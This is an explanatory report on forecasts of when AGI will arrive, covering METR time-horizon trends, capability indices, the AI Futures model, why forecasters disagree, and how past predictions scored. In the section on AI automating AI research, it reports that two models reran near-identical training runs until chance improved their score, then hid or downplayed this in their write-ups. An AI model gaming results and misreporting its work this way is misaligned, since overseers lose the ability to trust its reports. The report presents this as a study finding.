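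The newest figures favour the fast trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evaluations on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (40 hours), and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The horizon was 16 hours in April. Doubling every 105 days would have raised it to about 43 hours by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, while doubling every seven months would have raised it to 26. The comparison isn't exact, because METR added longer tasks in between. At the new rate, the horizon would grow from 40 hours to a work-year in the spring of 2028, the same date as before.

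The doubling time may not stay constant, and some forecasters expect it to shrink because the planning and error-correction that let an AI complete a project lasting weeks should also let it complete one lasting months. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, starting from 105 days, the horizon would reach a work-year in 18 months instead of 24. It would become infinite in under three years, because the doubling times of 105, 94.5, 85 days and so on add up to only 1,050 days. One of Todd's readers objected that junior programmers who can manage a task of several weeks can't necessarily run a project of several years.

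There is also a case for a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the January update, attributes much of the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. Companies could increase this spending quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, and the post predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once it was a large part. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

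### What a year-long horizon would mean

Seven doublings of AI's time horizon may be harder to achieve from some starting points than from others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimate from data how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between two minutes and half an hour. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

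Progress stayed fast after models crossed the easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so that stretch alone doesn't explain the recent acceleration. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of two hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours ten months later, a doubling about every 115 days. Nguyen and Fithian found a nearly straight line above half an hour, which is what an extrapolation needs, but they had few tasks longer than a day to check it against.

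A work-year of METR's tasks would also differ from a year in someone's job. METR says its time estimates reflect how long a new hire or freelancer with little background knowledge would take, and that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. AI does much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. METR (2026) adds that most projects lasting months require working with other people, whereas its tasks are self-contained. It therefore calls guesses about the effects of a months- or years-long horizon "fraught".

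The fast trend may be partly specific to work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures of ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models on them. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but from different starting points, and expects time horizons across all valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

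Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons on real work grew as fast as METR's, doubling every 105 days, the factor of 33 would amount to five doublings, or a lag of only about 17 months. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations. If that slower growth continued, it would delay the date of AGI much more than the low starting point does, though four months is a short time from which to estimate a trend.

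### Capability indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks, or standard tests of AI, so that it doesn't depend on one set of tasks. It uses item-response theory, the statistical method behind many school exams, to estimate the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. A model that does well on hard tests scores higher than one that does equally well on easy ones, and Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones. Epoch believes that growth in the index sped up in early 2024.

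An index that combines so many tests has no natural units. An employer would find 160 index points harder to interpret than sixteen hours of work. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability guarantees, as a thermometer does, that each additional unit represents the same increase. If so, the index could show a straight line while ability is accelerating, or show an acceleration that isn't real.

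Whether Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend depends on which models it is compared with. On Anthropic's own version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders converted the same data to Epoch's scale so they could include models from OpenAI and Google, and found that it was roughly on trend. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index, so some of the gain may have been catching up.

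Deriving a date for AGI from a capability index requires deciding which score counts as AGI, and high scores have so far been a poor guide to whether a model has reached it. Epoch tried the two models at the top of its index on its own staff's work, and neither met the standard it sets for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

### The AI Futures Model

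The AI Futures Project's model combines the feedback loop from Davidson's model with measurements of what AI can do. It projects effective compute and estimates how much is needed for an "automated coder", AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. After that point in the model, AI speeds up research, and the model gives later dates for a superhuman AI researcher and for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything.

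The first version used METR's time horizon to set the requirement for an automated coder, which led to large changes in April 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from 2032 to mid-2030. New models and METR's new task set had convinced them that the horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

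Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. METR had no measurements showing that one year was enough.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) saw "huge weaknesses" in the old time-horizon method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* said it was unclear which time horizon would amount to full coding automation, and "even unclear whether any finite value would". People also disagreed strongly about how much the time horizon's doubling time would shrink, which could change the date enormously. The update added two other ways to set the requirement, coding uplift and revenue, and each author decided how much weight to give each method.

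Coding uplift is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the calculation extrapolates the excess over 1. In the simple version, Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the automated coder. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives the following dates.

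| Input changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32, as in the full model | September 2028 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift today is 4, as Anthropic's staff estimated | September 2027 |
| Uplift today is 1.2, the top of the range METR found | May 2029 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, the bottom of that range | Spring 2030 |

Uplift does make the requirement easier to judge, as intended, since raising it from 20 to 32 delays the date by only four months. But today's uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon, and plausible values for it put the date anywhere from 2027 to 2030. METR thinks its own range is too low, because engineers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic's figure comes from an informal staff survey and is probably too high. The doubling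 time is less affected, provided that staff exaggerate by a similar amount each time.

Revenue is harder to inflate than benchmark scores, because customers pay for models they find useful. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to assume how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. If it were a hundred times the present amount, revenue would reach that level in four years at the 2024 rate and in a little over two at the early 2026 rate.

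Methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates in August, which surprised and somewhat encouraged the authors. This is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts, because all three methods feed the same projection of effective compute and the same people chose the inputs.

The August medians for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, assuming companies go as fast as technically feasible. All three gave it about a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, but Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance by April 2030 and Lifland by October 2070. In November, the authors moved their forecasts earlier again after METR's report on Anthropic.

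Some of the model's inputs are other people's opinions. In April the authors gave a little weight to repeated claims by AI company researchers that automated research was coming soon. Kokotajlo would have chosen a doubling time for uplift of about 3.5 months based on the Anthropic surveys, but he settled on five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought it was slower. Averaging his forecast with theirs therefore counts some of their judgement twice.

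## Why informed people reach different dates from the same evidence

Kokotajlo and Lifland work on the same model and argue over its inputs, yet in August 2026 the dates by which they gave a 90% chance of an automated coder were forty years apart. Sarma and colleagues write that people across the field who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different dates. Most of the disagreement is about whether today's methods can produce general competence, whether AI research will speed itself up, and how long new capabilities take to spread through the economy.

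### How much disagreement survives matched definitions

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has one of the later forecasts among people who follow AI closely. In November 2026, his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo, talking with Erdil on Patel's podcast, thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Those dates are 13 years apart but refer to different events. Both did forecast the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, which Erdil put at about 20% and Kokotajlo at above 50%.

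That one difference is enough to produce most of the gap in dates. If such an explosion would bring full automation within a year or so, Erdil's 20% and his even odds by 2040 imply that, without an early explosion, he gives full automation by 2040 a chance of 0.3/0.8, or 37.5%. Raising the 20% to 50%, with the rest of his view unchanged, increases the chance of full automation by 2040 only from 50% to 69%, but it moves the median about ten years earlier, to 2029 or 2030. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would move someone from 20% to 50%, so one good piece of evidence could be enough to close a ten-year gap between two people's medians.

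Erdil's own date has moved further than that. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, an Epoch AI podcast from his time there, he debated his colleague Matthew Barnett. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil thought it would take 30 to 35 years or more for AI to drive substantial economic growth, and Barnett thought 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly about whether acting independently in the world is much harder than specialised intelligence.

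Using the same definition doesn't always reduce disagreement this much. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who answered an identically worded question about HLMI still gave widely different forecasts.

### Whether today's methods are enough

People who expect larger versions of current systems, with modest improvements, to reach AGI mostly give dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and colleagues associate the view that AGI needs better architectures with dates in the 2030s and 2040s, and the view that deep learning lacks something basic with dates in the 2050s or later.

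The case for current methods rests on scaling laws. Each time developers multiply the computing power and data used in training, a model's prediction errors fall by a predictable fraction, and this has held over several orders of magnitude. Critics answer that a model can get better at predicting text without becoming generally competent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argues that language models have no working model of the physical world and can't plan. Developers are also running out of text, and by one estimate they will exhaust the stock of good public human writing between 2026 and 2032.

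Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, made a different objection. AI companies were paying a supply chain of firms to create practice environments where models learned to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. Patel thought this made little sense if a human-like learner was close, since such a learner would pick up these skills on the job. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had just said that the age of scaling was ending and 2026 would begin another age of research (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

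A year later, the evidence still fits both views. AI has proved famous theorems, which few skeptics of current methods expected so soon. But even the strongest models fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests at Epoch AI.

Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though he hasn't decided that today's models are general learners. He changed his mind about who will fix their weaknesses, and now expects AI to do that research itself. Kokotajlo likewise expects problems such as AI's need for huge amounts of data to "melt away" once AI research is automated. If they are right, a missing idea delays AGI by a year or two. Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, that current systems can't invent the architecture that would replace them. People would then have to find it, and trends in computing power or task length can't be used to predict when they will.

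### Whether AI research speeds itself up

AI companies are using AI to do research. Patel cites OpenAI figures showing that the tenth of its researchers who use AI most increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to over $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's research and development work, up from under 1% in February.

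These figures measure how much AI the companies use, and a company can use a lot of AI without getting much from it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind many of November's shorter timelines, tried to measure progress itself. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic, whose pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The speed-up falls from 2 times to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI's share is still 80%, its contribution alone makes progress about 1.3 times as fast, compared with 1.8 times on the main estimate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

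AI agents have done less well in tests of whole research projects. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the main questions of two unpublished papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference. The agent's two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

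The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and fixing nearly every fault they encountered. Nine of 11 colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. Their weakness was judgement. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the human experts later gave, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways.

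Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But the models also did badly in Epoch AI's test, which had an objective score. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a training technique as good as one that researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no improvement.

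Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups hid this or played it down. Someone therefore has to check everything such a model reports, which uses up some of the time it saves. Two newer models had probably seen the human technique in training and still didn't fully match it, so models had trouble carrying out good ideas as well as coming up with them.

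Fable 5's result may be a poor guide to what Anthropic's researchers can do with AI, because Kirgis and colleagues note that the company deliberately limited that model's ability to do frontier AI research. Owen and Bye also call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Agents do much better when a program can score each attempt. For example, Prime Intellect had agents shorten the training of a small language model, telling them only that a better method than the baseline existed, and Kirgis and colleagues list this among the tasks on which AI has beaten expert humans.

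### The bottleneck argument

Even an excellent AI system doing research would have to wait for experiments. Suppose a ten-week project includes six weeks of waiting for training runs to finish. If AI does all the thinking and coding instantly, the project still takes six weeks, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. The usual reply is that a better researcher needs fewer experiments. If AI also chooses experiments well enough to need only half as many, the project takes three weeks and the speed-up is 3.3 times. The speed-up therefore depends heavily on how far good judgement can replace computing power, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were weakest at judgement.

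Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo is over how far this replacement can go. In what he calls a software-only singularity, AI keeps improving how efficiently it uses a fixed stock of computing power, by many orders of magnitude, and makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence supports only a 10 to 20% chance of this happening in the next three years.

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, tries to measure the loop and concludes that it would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. A simple version shows why the threshold matters. Let s be the further gain that each gain in AI brings about by improving research. One doubling of ability then leads to

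1 + s + s² + s³ + …

doublings in total. If s is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − s), and if s is 1 or more, it has no limit. A loop five to ten times too weak has an s of between 0.1 and 0.2, so one doubling leads to only 1.11 to 1.25 in total. At 0.8 it would lead to five.

Naam argues that s is low because ideas get harder to find and each step needs far more resources than the last. METR's report, which came out six weeks later, weakens the argument that AI isn't yet speeding up research much. But Naam could still be right, because AI can double the pace of research once without the pace continuing to rise. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a commentary on the Kirgis study, adds that some bottlenecks may be hidden today because something else limits progress first.

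Patel responds to the claim that data is one of these bottlenecks. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement than better designs did. But the data had improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text, and AI could do that kind of work too.

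Patel also doubts that the breakthroughs needed much originality. He cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas, who thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining existing ideas. If so, persistent search might have found it. This is easier to believe in hindsight, since nobody remembers the other combinations that would have led nowhere. Still, Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the progress at AI companies depends on open-ended research.

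### How fast capability spreads

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the Kirgis study. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to build products around a new capability, learn to trust them and reorganise their work. They cite a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use.

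Much of the evidence that Sarma and colleagues review fits this view. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of Danish workers found hardly any effect on the labour market up to early 2024. These results are old by AI standards, and METR's more recent estimates show a slight speedup for programmers. People who expect fast change also have a reasonable answer to the electricity comparison, which is that a capable enough AI could help a factory owner redesign the factory in a way a dynamo couldn't.

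A reader who accepts the case for slow change should push back their date for economic transformation, perhaps to the 2040s or later, but needn't change their date for AGI much. Slow adoption affects the arrival of AGI indirectly, by leaving companies with less revenue to spend on the next generation of data centres and less experience of real work to train AI on.

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) splits the short-timeline view into three claims: that AI will soon automate and accelerate AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Someone who gives each claim an 85% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, should give all three together a 61% chance. Someone who gives each claim a 60% chance should give all three 22%. Both people think each claim is more likely than not, but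 only the first expects the world to change completely within a few years.

### What this means for an outsider

Outsiders can't easily settle these disagreements by trusting whoever has seen the most evidence, because informed people can interpret the same evidence differently. METR's staff saw non-public evidence inside Anthropic, and METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, leaving both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers very uncertain. Kirgis and colleagues read the same logs but disagreed about whether the agents had failed through lack of creativity, poor judgement or getting locked into an early idea. Some of the core team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was near, and they warn that this could have influenced how they designed the study and interpreted its results.

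When the evidence is this inconclusive, informed people and outsiders both rely on their general expectations about technology. Erdil knows Patel's argument well and still puts the probability of an early explosion at only about 20%, which is a reason for caution for anyone convinced by Patel. Patel's disagreement is likewise a reason for caution for anyone who sides with Erdil. Neither argument justifies near-certainty about a date, but the disagreement doesn't make every date equally reasonable. Even Naam, who argues against an intelligence explosion, expects "incredibly rapid AI progress" by the standards of almost any other technology.

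### What would change their minds

The two sides have no agreed list of tests, but they point to some of the same ones. Sarma and colleagues suggest that people with long timelines should reconsider if AI completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first could happen soon, since the best models already succeed half the time on tasks that take about a week. Anthropic's 26% is about half the threshold for the second, but that test is harder to judge because a company might say that AI "leads" a project in which people still make the important decisions.

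Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study regularly, and Epoch AI plans to repeat and expand its own. If AI began to pass these tests, sceptics would find it hard to object, since they had designed or relied on the tests themselves. If much stronger models still failed, that would count against the view that skill at well-defined problems is enough to automate research.

Unfamiliar video games, one of the measures Patel proposed, offer another test because people master them much faster than AI does. Kirgis and colleagues cite an Epoch AI experiment in which leading models failed to improve at a complex board game over 30 attempts, even though they could keep notes. Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online store, by the end of 2027. Reaching that level would surprise many people with long timelines, but it would be stronger evidence of general learning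 if AI needed only a few hours of practice.

The shortest forecasts can also be checked as their dates pass. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had deliberately slowed AI development and nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028. The dispute over economic change may last longer because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, both sides would expect weak productivity figures at this stage.

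## Which forecasters have been accurate so far

Many older predicted dates for human-level AI have passed, and researchers have scored several sets of short-range forecasts about AI's test results and revenue. It is too early to score forecasts that AGI will arrive by 2030 or 2050.

### Predictions from 1950 to 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a collection of 257 AI predictions dating back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint of a range and the median answer of a survey. If someone predicted only superintelligence, or only a partial AI, he used that date unchanged.

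The 95 predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. The clearest pattern was a cluster 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, which included 21 of the 62 predictions labelled "expert" and 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and they looked much like the rest. A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is close enough to make the work sound important, but far enough away that their careers will be over before the prediction can be checked. Another theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, fit the data poorly, since only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

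Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results. Experts tend to judge well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right, but people who predict AGI don't get that feedback.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012) became known for reporting that AI experts predict no differently from anyone else, a finding that came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the data had no column for experts. The column used instead recorded how each person arrived at a date, and "expert authority" meant roughly that they had relied on an expert's intuition, possibly their own. Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec therefore appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the mistake in a post with the same title, adding that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

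When Armstrong sorted the forecasters by occupation, 54% of the dates given by people working specifically on AGI were 10 to 25 years after the forecast, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions, gives median dates of 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, counting only predictions made since 2000. These gaps could exist even if neither group knew more than the other, because people who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it.

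The way people collect predictions also favours early dates. Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 and Mitchell Kapor bet against it, but the original data counted only Kurzweil's side as a prediction. AI Impacts roughly estimates in *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* that such effects make the dates in public statements less than a decade earlier than those in survey answers.

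The bias was probably larger in the field's early years. All six of the cleaned dataset's predictions from before 1980 put human-level AI less than 30 years away, so all six were wrong. But Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people in the 1970s, and most of them did not expect human-level AI by 2014. Armstrong and Sotala entered his whole survey as one prediction.

The median date in the original data was 2030. If AGI arrives around then, the median of these often-mocked forecasts will have been very accurate, though someone who always predicts that AGI is twenty years away will also be right eventually.

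### The persuasion tournament

Forecasts with probabilities are easier to judge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved, out of 172 in the 2022 persuasion tournament.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The other three AI questions were about scores on the standard tests MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

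The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They had expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts for the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were also further off. Perhaps specialists generally expect their own technology to do well, and of these technologies only AI did. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions.

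Individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions were about quantities that change slowly, for which such a rule is hard to beat. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the rule either.

### People who expected fast progress

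At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people about where AI would stand at the end of the year. It recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and they were far from typical. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

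| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
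| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's forecasters predicted test results well but real-world outcomes badly. Their revenue forecast was too low, partly because the survey gave an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, and many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling $6.4 billion would have given about $19 billion, well short of actual revenue.

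AI 2027, the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, was more aggressive still. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario. At a pace of 50%, something due six months after publication would take a year. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation in October 2025, while a company in the scenario reached it in June.

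If progress had continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of happening in 2027. This is a good record for a story that many readers took as science fiction. But the 65% depends on averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and taking their median gives 84%. AI's time horizon for coding was growing at 104% of the pace in a central run of the forecasters' old model, or at 66% of the pace on a graph they had published that contained an error.

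They chose one of the less flattering totals, so there is little sign that they graded themselves generously. Other forecasters have, including Kurzweil, who gave himself 86% on his 1999 predictions for 2009, while outside assessors put the figure at about half. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his predictions as one of its five case studies.

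The grade for AI 2027 has since risen. Its authors gave a preliminary figure of about 75% in July, and Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70 to 90% in August. In February they had listed AI's contribution to software research as behind schedule. By November, based on METR's report on Anthropic, they estimated that AI's effect on the speed of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Both assessments could be right, but an outsider who relied on the February grade would have had to reverse their view of the most important measure within nine months.

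### Todd's scorecard

Todd compared groups of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He also scored his own forecasts, including some he made after joining the LEAP panel in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
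|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | Passed 3 hours in April |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July, by Todd's count |
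| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

On FrontierMath, Todd's forecast of 32% was higher than most of the panel's. Months earlier, AI Digest's volunteers, enthusiasts who had signed up through a newsletter, had given a median forecast of 40% for a date a year sooner. Their median was within one percentage point of the actual result. The panel had better credentials but did much worse than the volunteers on this question.

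Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the older trend, but the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If a score doubles at regular intervals, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a model can score poorly until shortly before it does well.

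Forecasters have erred in both directions. Most correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd's forecast that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in combined revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

### What company leaders got wrong

Todd's mild verdict on company leaders seems at odds with their best-known predictions. On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted at the Council on Foreign Relations that within three to six months we would be in a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He said that within twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The first deadline passed that September. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the prediction as missed, along with Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a forecast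 by Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI. Of the five predictions it counts as settled, one came true.

Some of these verdicts are too harsh, given what the forecasters actually said. Altman wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents" join the workforce that year, a hedged claim that is hard to prove wrong. Amodei hadn't specified whose code he meant, and in October 2025 he maintained that the 90% figure was already true at Anthropic and some of its customers. It was false for the world's code as a whole, which is what most people thought he meant.

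AI Forecast Ledger also grades each prediction as a hit or a miss at its deadline, so one that comes true three months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd looked at the size of the error. He found that people would have done pretty well if they had allowed six to 18 months for whatever company leaders expected in six. That correction is useful for planning the next year but less useful for AGI. Something forecast for six months that takes 18 is a year late, but it has also taken three times as long as expected. AGI forecast for five years from now could therefore take six years if the delay is again one year, or 15 if it again takes three times as long.

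The choice of predictions also matters, because the site logs the "loudest" ones and predictions of slow AI progress rarely get attention. The superforecasters' 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold made no headlines, though it was a worse forecast than many of the loud predictions.

### Mathematics

In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Less than two years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about how fluids flow. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

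The LEAP panel's experts were deeply divided over whether AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. The result in 2026 favours the optimists, but only modestly. If one expert gave it 81% and another 30%, roughly the panel's upper and lower quartiles, the result favours the first by 2.7 to 1. An expert who gave 81% by 2040 could also have been astonished that it happened as early as 2026. Todd, who was more bullish than most of the panel, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it, in a July 2025 forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy".

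Todd had expected AI to get good at hard problems with known answers well before it had new ideas. Many people shared that expectation, and it was reasonable. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala had similarly distinguished "grind", which people can forecast because it takes a known kind of work, from "insight", which they can't. Their example of insight was solving famous open problems in mathematics. In 2026, it turned out that anyone with a strong enough model and enough computing power could get a good deal of that insight.

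The Olympiad result better shows how little one correct prediction reveals about a forecaster. AI Forecast Ledger credits Yudkowsky with predicting a gold medal by 2025, in a bet with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. But both men thought it would probably not happen. Yudkowsky had put the chance at at least 16%, and Christiano at 8%. Going by those figures, the result favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by about 2 to 1.

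Mathematics also shows how far a milestone can be from AGI. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to solve a Millennium problem in 27 years and to reach HLMI, when machines outperform people at every task, in 24. AI solved a Millennium problem first, and it still can't do most jobs. A forecaster who predicted the date of the proof perfectly and used the survey to infer when HLMI would arrive would have wrongly concluded that it already had.

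### From test scores to AGI

People who put weight on these records argue that AGI dates from forecasters who expected fast progress deserve more trust, because those forecasters have been closer to the truth than the ones who expected slow progress. They reason that someone who understands where AI is heading should be good at forecasting both next year's test scores and AGI.

The record contains less evidence than the number of scored questions suggests. In the persuasion tournament, experts gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to all four AI results. If each group counts as a single forecaster and the four results are independent, the likelihood ratios multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. A reader who started out undecided about which group understood AI better would then be 98% sure it was the experts. But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four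 results. If they count as one piece of evidence with a ratio of 2.5, roughly the ratio of the two groups' averages, the reader should be only 71% sure.

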